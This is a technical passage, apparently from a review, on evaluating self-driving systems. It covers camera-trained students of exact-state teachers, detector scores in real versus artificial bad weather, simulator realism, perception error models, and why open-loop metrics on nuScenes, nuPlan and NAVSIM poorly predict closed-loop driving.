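In hundreds of trials at the blind corners, Yin and colleagues had each policy take over the same car at the same moment while the other traffic replayed its recorded movements. Both policies slowed at similar rates once the hidden car came into view, so the camera policy's extra margin came entirely from its slower approach. In one example, the camera policy stopped before the corner and edged forward until it could see the crossing car, while the exact-state policy accelerated through the junction ahead of that car.

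This policy sped up at empty corners. That may have been safe in the simulator, where the policy was given the distance to the other car. On a road, a perception system could not detect a car behind a building, so it would pass the planner the same list of detected objects as for an empty side road.

A driving system may not detect that information is missing. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) tested the effect of this in a small motorway simulator that hid 10, 25 or 50 per cent of nearby vehicles at each step and added noise. A teacher with access to the exact state guided a student that had only this incomplete, noisy view. With weak, constant guidance, the student's average reward fell from 138 to 122 to 96 as more vehicles were hidden.

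Haklidir also tried to strengthen the guidance whenever the student was uncertain. Five small networks predicted the next observation, and Haklidir used disagreement between their predictions as the sign of uncertainty. With half the vehicles hidden, the predictions quickly became very similar, and guidance fell to its minimum within about 3,000 steps. The networks were predicting sensor readings, and the hidden vehicles were missing from those readings too. Haklidir suggests training the networks to predict the exact state instead, but has not tested this. The vehicles also vanished independently at each step, so they often reappeared immediately, whereas a pedestrian behind a parked van can stay hidden for much longer.

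### From plain boxes to real images

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes a three-stage training process for moving from drawn images to real ones. Its simulator, Gigapixel, represents vehicles and obstacles as plain boxes, lanes as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres.

1. A small teacher learns by self-play from exact state, for 25 billion steps, on streets from nuPlan.
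2. A larger student learns from images of the box world, for 150 million steps. Copies of the student drive the vehicles. At the moments they reach, the software makes a copy of the scene and lets the teacher drive on for four seconds, and the student learns to propose the teacher's path.
3. The researchers pair real camera images with box-world drawings of the same moments. They freeze the part of the student that plans and retrain only its perception, so that a real image produces nearly the same internal numbers and the same plan as the matching drawing.

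Learning from a teacher takes far less computing than trial and error from images. In a comparison with a smaller network, trial and error took about 3,000 times as many steps to reach the same score.

In the third stage, transferring driving skill from the box world to real images depends on keeping the planner fixed and making the new perception closely match the old one's internal numbers. With both, a simpler version of the student that proposes a single path scored 33.2 on HUGSIM, the test with streets rebuilt from real footage. It scored 18.5 without the matching and 15.8 when the researchers also let the planner change.

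The full student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM. The same network trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7, or 38.1 with extra simulated training data. The simpler student had a larger lead, scoring 33.2 against 20.7 for an imitation-trained version of its network.

In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the imitator scored 32.5 and the researchers' student scored 21.6. After watching these drives, the researchers concluded that the imitator often escaped by driving fast, while the student gave way and got stuck. Across the whole test, the imitator's average collision speed was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the student. This supports their view that the imitator drove less safely, though getting stuck among aggressive drivers is also a problem.

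NAVSIM-v2, an extension of NAVSIM, scores plans from the car's recorded positions and then from nearby positions off the recorded path, using reconstructed images for the latter. The student scored 50.1 overall, and the imitator scored 48.3. The student did worse than the imitator from the recorded positions (77.8 to 80.9) but better from the off-path positions (63.5 to 59.4). Self-play had given it practice at recovering from places where a careful human driver rarely ends up. With the extra simulated data, the imitator scored 54.7.

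These comparisons are between two camera drivers, so they don't show how much the student lost by giving up exact state. The researchers acknowledge that a teacher with exact state may act on things the student cannot recover from its images. A world of boxes also lacks debris, unusual obstacles, weather and changes in light.

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives scores for both a teacher with exact state and its camera student. On the original NAVSIM, the teacher scored 95.8 and the student scored 94.8, as did the human drivers in the recordings. On NAVSIM-v2, the teacher scored 55.6 and the student 51.5. Both scored 84.1 from the recorded positions, so the whole difference came from positions off the recorded path, where the teacher scored 65.4 and the student 60.8.

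The one-point gap understates the loss from using a camera, because the comparison favors the student. The student proposes 64 paths and picks one with a scoring network trained to predict the parts of NAVSIM's score, while the teacher drives without this step. With extra simulated training scenes, the student scored 57.1 on NAVSIM-v2, higher than the teacher. NAVSIM plans also last only four seconds, which leaves little time for a hidden road user to appear. When the student copied the teacher's paths for the recorded routes alone, it scored 93.6 on the original NAVSIM, slightly below the 93.9 it got from copying human drivers. It scored above 93.9 only when the teacher also supplied paths to other destinations, which no recording contains.

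None of the experiments with Learning by Cheating, LEAD, Pictura or Gigapixel put a policy in a physical car. Xiaomi put the teacher from *DriveZero* in a small fleet of cars after retraining it by self-play on the company's own driving data. The cars' perception software supplied the list of objects and the map, which had previously come from the simulator. The engineers mixed recorded output from that software into the policy's training to prepare it for mistakes in the list. Xiaomi demonstrated the system on a crowded urban road, but the report gives no figures for distance, takeovers or collisions on these drives, and all its results for the camera student come from benchmarks.

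## How perception changes under bad weather, sensor faults and simulated images

On the road, Xiaomi's planner can drive only as well as the list of objects from its perception software allows, whatever the weather. Developers usually test perception on recordings from good weather, on the same recordings with artificial rain or noise added, or on simulated images. Scores from any of these tests can be far from the score on real data recorded in bad conditions, and some are too low rather than too high.

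### How researchers score a detector

An object detector gives each object it reports a box, a class such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers compare these boxes with labels, boxes that people drew around the real objects. A detection counts as correct if it is close enough to a label. Many tests measure closeness by overlap, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover, and require an overlap of at least 0.5 or 0.7.

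Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector has found. Average precision, or AP, combines the two. The scoring program goes through the boxes from most to least confident and notes the precision each time recall rises. Suppose a street has four road users and the detector reports four boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right. It finds the first two road users with a precision of 1. When it finds the third, three of its four boxes are right, so precision is 0.75. It never finds the fourth, which counts as 0:

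AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69

The version in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) averages precision at 40 recall levels, which gives the same answer here. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes such as cars, buses and pedestrians. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.

The score is 0.69 whether the detector missed a parked car on the far side of the street or a child in front of the bumper, because the calculation doesn't account for which road user was missed. In a large test, one miss barely changes the score. A detector that finds 999 of 1,000 pedestrians with no false alarms scores 0.999.

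The nuScenes dataset has a second score that gives half its weight to mAP. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) explains that the other half measures errors in position, size, direction and speed. These errors are closer to what a planner needs, but they are measured only for objects the detector found, so a missed child adds nothing to the position error.

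### What goes wrong in the sensors

A lidar registers an object only if enough of its pulse comes back. *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, a 2023 study by Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues from the self-driving company Waabi, uses an equation in which the returning power falls with the fourth power of distance for a target of a given cross-section. Doubling the distance therefore leaves a sixteenth of the power, even in clear air. Fog weakens the return further. If it removes 2 per cent of the remaining light in every metre, 13 per cent survives the round trip to a van 50 metres away (0.98¹⁰⁰), and only 4 per cent if the van is 80 metres away.

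Droplets, snowflakes and the spray behind a lorry reflect part of a lidar pulse before it reaches an object, so the lidar records points where there is nothing solid. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists these early reflections and false points, along with the sparser points that remain on real objects.

Lidar also produces errors in good weather. A pulse that hits glossy paint at a shallow angle can bounce away from the sensor and leave a gap in the scan of a car's side. Metal or water can reflect a pulse onto a second surface, and the lidar then records "ghost" points, for instance floating behind a truck.

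Raindrops, dirt and glare degrade camera images, as does fog, which reduces contrast. At night less light reaches each pixel, so random noise makes up more of the image. *FogDrive* (2026) describes fog as degrading the camera most, weakening lidar, and leaving radar largely unaffected.

A system that combines sensors also needs the exact direction each one points. If a bump turns the lidar by one degree relative to the camera, its points shift 0.87 metres to one side at a distance of 50 metres, more than the width of a pedestrian. The software may then assign the pedestrian the distance of a wall behind them.

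### Scores in real weather

*RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on K-Radar, a collection of drives in seven kinds of real weather. These are some of the AP scores for finding sedans:

| Detector | Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Lidar | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| TED-M | Camera and lidar | 77.2 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 64.3 | 36.3 |
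| DPFT | Camera and radar | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| RTNH | Radar | 49.9 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 44.5 |

The lidar detector scores 32 points higher than the radar detector in normal weather but seven points lower in heavy snow. A team that chose between them using a clear-weather benchmark would therefore pick the one that performs worse in heavy snow.

Weather alone can't explain all the differences between the columns. Both radar systems scored higher in fog than in normal weather, and fog doesn't improve radar, so the foggy drives probably had easier traffic. The weather labels are also only a rough guide to sensing conditions. *RAF* (2026) instead sorts the 58 K-Radar sequences by how clear the camera image was. The view was clear in 21 sequences, completely hidden by snow, rain or fog in 9, and partly obscured in the other 28.

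### Real faults against artificial ones

Researchers often test robustness by adding computed snowflakes, fog or noise to clear recordings. In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to check such tests against real data, arguing that artificial weather leaves out much of what happens on a winter road, such as ice on the sensors and snow-covered cars.

Researchers drove about 700 kilometres in Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024 with a camera, a lidar and two radars, and labelled 10,117 frames. About three-quarters of the frames contain bad weather or a sensor fault, and the rest are clean. They then used published simulation methods to make damaged copies of some clean recordings. They trained detectors only on clean data and tested them on both the real and the artificial faults.

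The table gives the AP for cars. The ranges cover the different simulation methods, apart from one that evidently left the camera images unchanged.

| Condition | Camera, real | Camera, artificial | Lidar, real | Lidar, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 | 37.6 | 24.4 |
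| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5–31.5 | 31.1 | 24.6–33.2 |
| Tunnel | not tested | not tested | 67.4 | 33.2–34.4 |
| Camera and lidar misaligned | 15.8 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 3.7–6.8 |
| Blurred image | 15.0 | 23.3–29.6 | not tested | not tested |

The camera detector scored about three to four times as high in artificial fog as in real fog. But in light snow, its score with the closest artificial version was within 10 per cent of its score in real snow. Lidar mostly scored lower in the artificial tests than in real conditions.

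Wang and colleagues don't report a score on clean data, but the camera detector's score of 38.8 under artificial misalignment can serve as a baseline, because the misalignment moves only the lidar points and leaves the images untouched. Relative to that baseline, the detector's score fell by 35 per cent in light snow, 77 per cent in moderate snow, 80 per cent in fog, 42 per cent in strong light and 61 per cent with blurred images.

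The camera-only detector's score also fell by 59 per cent in the real misalignment recordings, even though it uses no lidar data that could be misaligned. The researchers drew their labels on the lidar points, so the labels may have been slightly off in those recordings, or the streets may have been harder. The lidar detector appears to have scored about 33 on untouched data, yet it scored 54 and 58 in real snow. The real and artificial tests used different streets, so the gaps between their scores reflect both how realistic the simulated weather was and how difficult the traffic was. S2R-Bench is good evidence that scores on artificial data can poorly predict scores on real data, but weaker evidence of how much of the error comes from the simulated weather.

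### When more snow gives a better score

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found a similar oddity when five detectors trained only on clear weather all scored higher as snowfall increased. They tested the detectors on their new benchmark, WADS-3D, which contains 30,104 labelled cars from snowy drives in northern Michigan, with heavier snowfall than most earlier collections. In the worst frames, snowflakes account for 28 per cent of all lidar points.

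They first filtered the snowflakes out of the data, which improved AP by 6.7 per cent on average. This confirms that falling snow harms detection, but the upward trend remained. They then compared the cars and found that those in heavier snow were no closer to the lidar but returned more points. The number of points on a car was one of the best predictors of whether a detector found it. A second dataset, from Canada, showed the same pattern.

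The likely cause is the snow lying on the cars. It makes them bulkier and scatters light in all directions, whereas bare paint reflects some pulses away from the sensor. Yang and Bos found both effects in a separate controlled study comparing clean cars with snow-covered ones. Simulations of snow usually add flakes to the air but leave the cars bare, so detection in them gets steadily worse.

Snow can still make detection much worse. K-Radar's lidar detectors lost more than half their score between clear weather and a snowstorm, whereas WADS-3D compares lighter snow with heavier snow. WADS-3D also labels only cars, so Yang and Bos don't yet know whether snow makes pedestrians easier to detect, and pedestrians have much less surface for snow to settle on. An engineer who saw only the average score for each level of snowfall could conclude that the detector copes well with blizzards, when it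 had mostly been tested on easier cars.

### Why artificial tests remain popular

Unlike real bad weather, artificial faults allow an engineer to test the same street with and without them. *FogDrive*, for example, provides 132,996 simulated frames that show each scene clear and in three densities of fog. Artificial tests can also include equipment failures that a fleet would rarely record. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) shuts off the lidar, narrows its field of view, removes some of its beams and blacks out cameras. The faults in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) include wet ground and interference between lidars.

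Scores on artificially damaged data can be reassuring. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a camera-and-lidar detector scored 74.9 mAP on clean nuScenes data and averaged 68.5 across 20 kinds of artificial damage. The camera-and-lidar detector in the K-Radar table lost 53 per cent of its score in real heavy snow. The roads, detectors and scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison, but the first result alone would give little reason to expect the second. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds that some recent detectors train on the same kinds of damage used to test them. Such a test cannot show how they would cope with a fault that nobody had simulated.

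In the CARLA driving simulator, bad weather mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar data stay ideal, according to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026). A driving program that uses lidar therefore gets clean distance measurements even in a simulated rainstorm. Lidar added nine points to the score of LEAD's camera-based student, but that gain was not tested with lidar data degraded by rain.

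Training on real bad-weather data seems to be the best remedy, where such data exists. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), lidar detectors trained on clear weather did very poorly on real Canadian snow. Adding some real snow to the training data improved them greatly, and training on real snow alone worked best. In S2R-Bench, training on data with real sensor faults instead of clean data raised the camera detector's score in fog from 7.9 to 21.5, although the detector also had more recordings to learn from.

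### Whether simulated sensor data produces the same detections

Engineers who test a detector on simulated images or lidar points need to know whether it finds the same objects in them as in real sensor data. In a test described in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), people rated simulated road images almost as natural as real ones (3.89 versus 3.98), but those ratings don't measure how a detector performs on either.

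Manivasagam and colleagues measured this directly for lidar. They recorded twenty 20-second stretches of driving on a Californian motorway, then rebuilt each one in simulation, with every vehicle in its recorded place. They ran the same driving software on the real and simulated lidar data and compared the results at each moment.

The detector's average precision (AP), the usual measure, differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 between real and simulated data. But when the researchers treated the detections on real data as the correct answers and scored the detections on simulated data against them, the agreement score was only 0.77. The detector made different mistakes on the simulated data, even though it made about as many as on the real data.

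When the researchers added some of the real lidar's stray points and echoes to the simulated data, agreement rose to 0.83 and the car's planned path moved closer to the path it planned from real data. However, the difference in AP grew slightly, so a team that tuned its simulator to match AP would have rejected the improvement.

Motion blur had the largest single effect. A spinning lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings. A car at 30 metres per second travels three metres in that time, so the car appears stretched or squashed in the scan. When the simulator froze the traffic during each scan, agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.49. Manivasagam and colleagues note that most simulators in academic use leave this effect out. Their test covered one motorway and kept the simulated car on its recorded path.

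Lindström and colleagues did the equivalent for cameras. They used NeRFs, neural networks that learn a scene from photographs and can then draw it from other viewpoints, to rebuild 111 scenes from nuScenes. Then they ran three detectors on real images and on rendered images from the same positions:

| Detector | mAP, real images | mAP, rendered images | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
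| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer perform equally well on real images, but in this simulator BEVFormer appears nearly 50% better. Comparing them on the rendered scenes would therefore measure which model is less affected by the renderer's flaws.

A simulator also has to draw views that the recording car never had. For this test, the researchers retrained the detector BEVFormer on images with similar flaws, which narrowed the gap between its detections on simulated and real images. Even so, when they moved the virtual cameras two metres sideways, the agreement between the two sets of detections fell from 77.4 to 59.5. Part of that drop may come from the change of position itself, which can hide different objects.

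The test also left out night scenes and heavy rain because no method at the time could render lens flare and water spray. The rebuilt scenes therefore could not reproduce the conditions in which real detectors perform worst.

Simulators have improved since then. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested the same end-to-end driving system, UniAD, on real images and on images from four simulators. Its average path error was 0.76 metres with real images, 0.82 with the paper's own simulator, 0.94 with HUGSIM, which was used to test the Gigapixel student, and 1.02 and 1.15 with the other two. The error was about a quarter higher in HUGSIM than with real images, so a low score there may be partly due to the simulated images. *Apollo World* (2026) still lists problems with rebuilt scenes, including flaws at new viewpoints and inserted objects that don't match their surroundings, and describes generative models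 that try to repair both.

Making simulated images photorealistic recovers only part of the detection accuracy lost in simulation. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, rebuilt recorded drives from two South Korean districts in a simulator, then used a generative model to make the images photorealistic. This reduced their distance from real images, on a standard measure, from 101 to 13. A detector that scored 52.2 mAP on the real images scored 24.8 on the plain simulator images and 32.0 on the photorealistic ones. Two other detectors reached 59 and 69 per cent of their real scores. Part of this shortfall comes from errors in position rather than appearance, because the corners of the rebuilt vehicles were off by more than half a metre on average.

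The same images were much better for training. A detector trained only on the photorealistic copies scored 90 per cent as high as one trained on the real images when both were tested on real data. A network can still learn what cars look like from a training set with many small errors, but in a test each of those errors can change a result.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo introduced its newest simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the other traffic, or use text prompts to add snow or change the time of day. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of the scene as Waymo's own sensors would record it.

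The model is appealing because it can generate events the fleet has never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Waymo also says that the model's scenes stay realistic when the simulated car takes a new route, whereas scenes rebuilt purely from recordings lose their realism.

Waymo's announcement contains many videos but no test of whether its perception software finds the same objects in generated data as in real data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also points out the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Waymo has plenty of recordings from ordinary streets, so it could run the test there by pairing real scenes with generated versions. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) sets up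 a similar comparison for cameras, using three fixed networks and matched pairs of real and synthetic images.

The simulated flooded street can't be compared with a real recording because none exists. Water is one of the surfaces that produce ghost points in a real lidar, and a model trained mainly on video has had little chance to learn where those points should appear. A simulated flood may still be a useful test of what the planner does once it knows about the water, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a real lidar would let the car detect it.

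### Adding realistic mistakes to exact state

Some engineers avoid rendering sensor data by using a perception error model, which adds the kinds of mistakes a real perception system makes to the simulator's exact state and passes the result to the planner. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed this partly because physically accurate sensor simulation takes too much computing to run in real time.

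At each step, the model randomly determines whether the perception system misses each object and, if not, how large the errors in the object's estimated position and speed are. The probabilities depend on factors such as distance and how much of the object is in view. Engineers estimate these probabilities by running a real detector on labelled recordings and counting its mistakes. Swift's designers similarly measured how far their drone's position estimates were from its true position.

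In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted perception error models to nuScenes and used them to test Apollo, an open-source driving program, in a simulator. They compared cameras, lidar and the two combined without simulating the sensors themselves. They also found limitations in the usual detection scores.

One limitation of average precision (AP) is that it scores each frame separately. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps into its lane 30 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15² / (2 × 6), or 18.75 metres, to stop. That leaves 11.25 metres, or 0.75 seconds, before it must start braking. If the detector processes ten frames a second, the car can still stop in time after missing the pedestrian in seven consecutive frames, but not after eight.

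Now take two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. The first one's misses are independent, so the chance that it misses the first eight frames is

0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

The second one's misses come in runs. Once it has missed the pedestrian, it has a 90 per cent chance of missing them again in the next frame, so an average run lasts ten frames, or one second. The chance that it misses the first eight frames is

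0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 0.048, or about one in 21.

Both detectors have a recall of 90 per cent, and if they raise equally few false alarms, they have the same AP. With the second detector, the car hits the pedestrian in about one in 21 such encounters. If the run lasts exactly ten frames, the car is still moving at 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h) when it reaches the pedestrian.

Tracking software widens the difference. If a detector loses a pedestrian for one frame, the tracker can carry the last known position forward, but it cannot do that for a pedestrian the detector has never found. Real misses also tend to last for several frames in a row because their causes persist. For example, a drop of water may stay on the lens, or a pedestrian may be wearing a coat in a colour that the training data lacked.

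How a simulator models missed detections also affects what a planner learns in training. When objects vanish at random, as in Haklidir's motorway simulator, the planner can learn to ignore the gaps. A planner trained with an error model that makes each miss depend on the one before would learn that an empty list of detected objects may stay wrong for a second or more, and that it should slow down where the view is poor.

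Error models work with fast simulators such as Waymax, which don't simulate sensors. They can't be used to test an end-to-end system that takes in pixels, because such a system has no list of objects to corrupt. Each one describes one version of one detector, so engineers have to refit it after a significant update. Error models can also reproduce only the mistakes in their data, so to model a detector's errors in thick fog, somebody first has to drive through thick fog and label what was there. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* notes that few lidar datasets contain fog or rain and none covers every kind and severity of weather.

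## Whether scores on recorded drives predict how a system drives

Recorded drives use images from real streets, so they avoid the problem of artificial sensor data. They can still give misleading scores, so simulation can't be the only cause. Part of the problem is how researchers score driving. In 2023, two papers discredited the usual score for recorded drives at the time, which was the distance between the path a system plans and the path the human driver took.

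### Why a recording hides compounding errors

The earlier example of a car that drifts two centimetres at every step assumed that the system never corrects itself. Real systems do react to being off course, and their reaction can matter more than the size of the drift. Suppose *x* is the car's distance from the human's path, *e* is the new error at each step, and *a* is the share of the old distance that remains after the system has reacted:

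next x = a × x + e

Three hypothetical systems each add 2 centimetres of error per step and take ten steps a second. The first has an *a* of 0.9, so it corrects a tenth of its distance from the path at each step and never gets more than 20 centimetres away. The second has an *a* of 1 and is a metre off after five seconds. The third has an *a* of 1.05, perhaps because it steers worse when it sees the unfamiliar view from off the path, and is 4.2 metres off after five seconds.

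An open-loop test resets *x* to zero before every step, so *a* has no effect and all three systems have the same error of 2 centimetres. Using a longer recording or asking for a longer plan would not distinguish them, because each plan would still start from the human's position.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. A distance score penalises sensible alternatives, such as waiting behind a stopped bus that the human overtook. It usually does not account for how other drivers would respond, and it leaves out the controller, which may follow a good path badly. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, not final evidence of driving quality.

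### The nuPlan results of 2023

nuPlan gives every planner the exact state, so perception errors can't explain its results. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared two kinds of nuPlan score. The open-loop score measures how far a plan departs from the human's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulations and covers collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road.

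| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Closed loop, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 | 76 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route. It had the best open-loop score despite having no information about other vehicles. In one closed-loop example, its errors built up until it left the road. IDM, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, stayed on the road in the same scene, but it lost open-loop points because it chose a different lane from the human driver.

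Dauner and colleagues also raised the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so they kept PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and trained a small network to adjust the other six to match human driving. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84. When the network also adjusted the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

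An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan contest, which ranked 25 teams on both open-loop and closed-loop scores. The top open-loop entry scored 88 in open loop and a respectable 82 and 85 in closed loop, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they write that it performed poorly in closed loop. Like the other leading entries, this entry combined a learned planner with hand-written rules. The planners that drove poorly were learned ones without such rules.

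The closed-loop scores also need some caution. Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that nuPlan's reactive traffic follows a rule similar to IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. IDM did about as well in replayed traffic, so this can't fully explain its score. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, and it chooses its path with a scoring rule that closely resembles nuPlan's own, so its score of 92 partly reflects how well it fits the test.

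### A network that never saw the road

The other finding concerned nuScenes, which many developers of end-to-end systems used to test planning. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network received no camera, lidar or map data.

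| System | Average path error over three seconds | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD (cameras) | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| VAD-Base (cameras and own motion) | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Motion-only network | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| Motion-only network without the turn command | 0.35 m | 0.23% |

The turn command revealed part of the answer, because the researchers set it to "left" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. Even without the command, the network had a slightly lower path error than VAD-Base, which received it.

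The network did so well because most driving in nuScenes is roughly straight, and a car's recent motion then predicts its next three seconds well. Emergencies are too rare to affect the average much. If a pedestrian steps out in one sample in 1,000, and the network's path is 10 metres too long because it doesn't brake, its average error rises by 1 centimetre. That average is 8 centimetres lower than VAD-Base's.

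The collision rate barely distinguished the blind network from VAD-Base, even though a driver that cannot see should collide more often. The two differed by two or three samples out of 4,819. The test also marked obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares, which was so coarse that the human driver's own path overlapped an obstacle in about 2 per cent of samples.

Zhai and colleagues call their network "an impractical toy" and expect that safe driving will need perception, but their result raises concerns about serious systems. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that end-to-end systems that receive the car's own speed tend to rely mainly on this kind of information to plan. A camera-based system can therefore score well on nuScenes while making little use of its cameras.

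### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM instead scores the outcome of a four-second plan. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, give the formula, which can be written as

NAVSIM score = 100 × C × D × (5P + 5T + 2M) / 12

*C* is 1 if the car causes no collision, and ½ or 0 if it does. *D* is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if not. *P* is progress, from 0 to 1. *T* is 1 if the time before a possible collision never gets too short, and *M* is 1 if the ride is comfortable. Otherwise, *T* and *M* are 0.

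Suppose a car makes 80 per cent of the possible progress, hits nothing, stays on the road and drives smoothly, but comes too close to a cyclist. *T* is then 0, and the score is 100 × (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 50. If the car left the cyclist enough room, the score would be 100 × (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 92. If it cut a corner across the pavement, *D* and the score would both be 0. The path the human driver took does not affect these scores.

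The formula penalizes timid driving only lightly. A car that stands still when it could safely have moved has a *P* of 0, but it can still score 100 × (0 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 58. In CARLA, the same car would have a Driving Score of zero because it would complete none of its route.

### Comparing NAVSIM with Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues collected published results to find out which open-loop scores predict the Driving Score in Bench2Drive. They took path errors for seven systems from *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). UniAD had the lowest error, at 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest Driving Score, at 37.72. The Hydra-NeXt system had the best Driving Score, 65.89, with an error of 0.92 metres. The same source lists two versions of a system called TCP, both with an error of 1.70 metres. They produce steering and braking commands differently, and their Driving Scores are 23.63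 and 36.78.

Lower path error is better, so if it predicted Driving Score perfectly, the rank correlation between the two would be -1. Wang and colleagues report -0.36, but the ranks in their table give -0.14. With only seven systems, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

The NAVSIM score did much better. Eight systems had both scores:

| System | NAVSIM score | Rank | Driving Score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
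|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems, the rank correlation is

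1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 8, so the result is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90.

Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress tracked the Driving Score best, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The collision part had a correlation of only 0.45, but all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so it did little to distinguish them. The low correlation therefore doesn't mean that collisions are unimportant.

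### SafeDrive's fall from third to fifth

SafeDrive estimates, for each path it considers, the risk of hitting each nearby road user at each moment. Of the eight systems, it had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, and it caused only 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes. Wang and colleagues argue that this caution lowered its Bench2Drive score, because a car there can lose points for driving too slowly or running out of time.

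The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is poor. SafeDrive also ranked third of the eight on progress, so it was not unusually slow by NAVSIM's measure. Wang and colleagues also say that the eight Driving Scores follow the version of the rules that does not count slow driving.

Kim and colleagues' published list of penalties includes one for driving too slowly, so they may have scored SafeDrive under stricter rules than the other systems. That would make the comparison unfair. Under the stricter rules, Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89, slightly below SafeDrive.

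SafeDrive may also have fallen in the ranking because the systems that overtook it have strengths NAVSIM cannot measure. Hydra-NeXt extends the older Hydra-MDP with a part that predicts steering and braking directly, so it can react faster to other traffic. It scored 2.1 points higher than Hydra-MDP on NAVSIM, where the car commits to one plan, and 13.9 points higher on Bench2Drive, where the car has to keep reacting. Chance may also have contributed, since a system's Driving Score varies by about 5 points from run to run and SafeDrive was only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

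### Why eight systems are thin evidence

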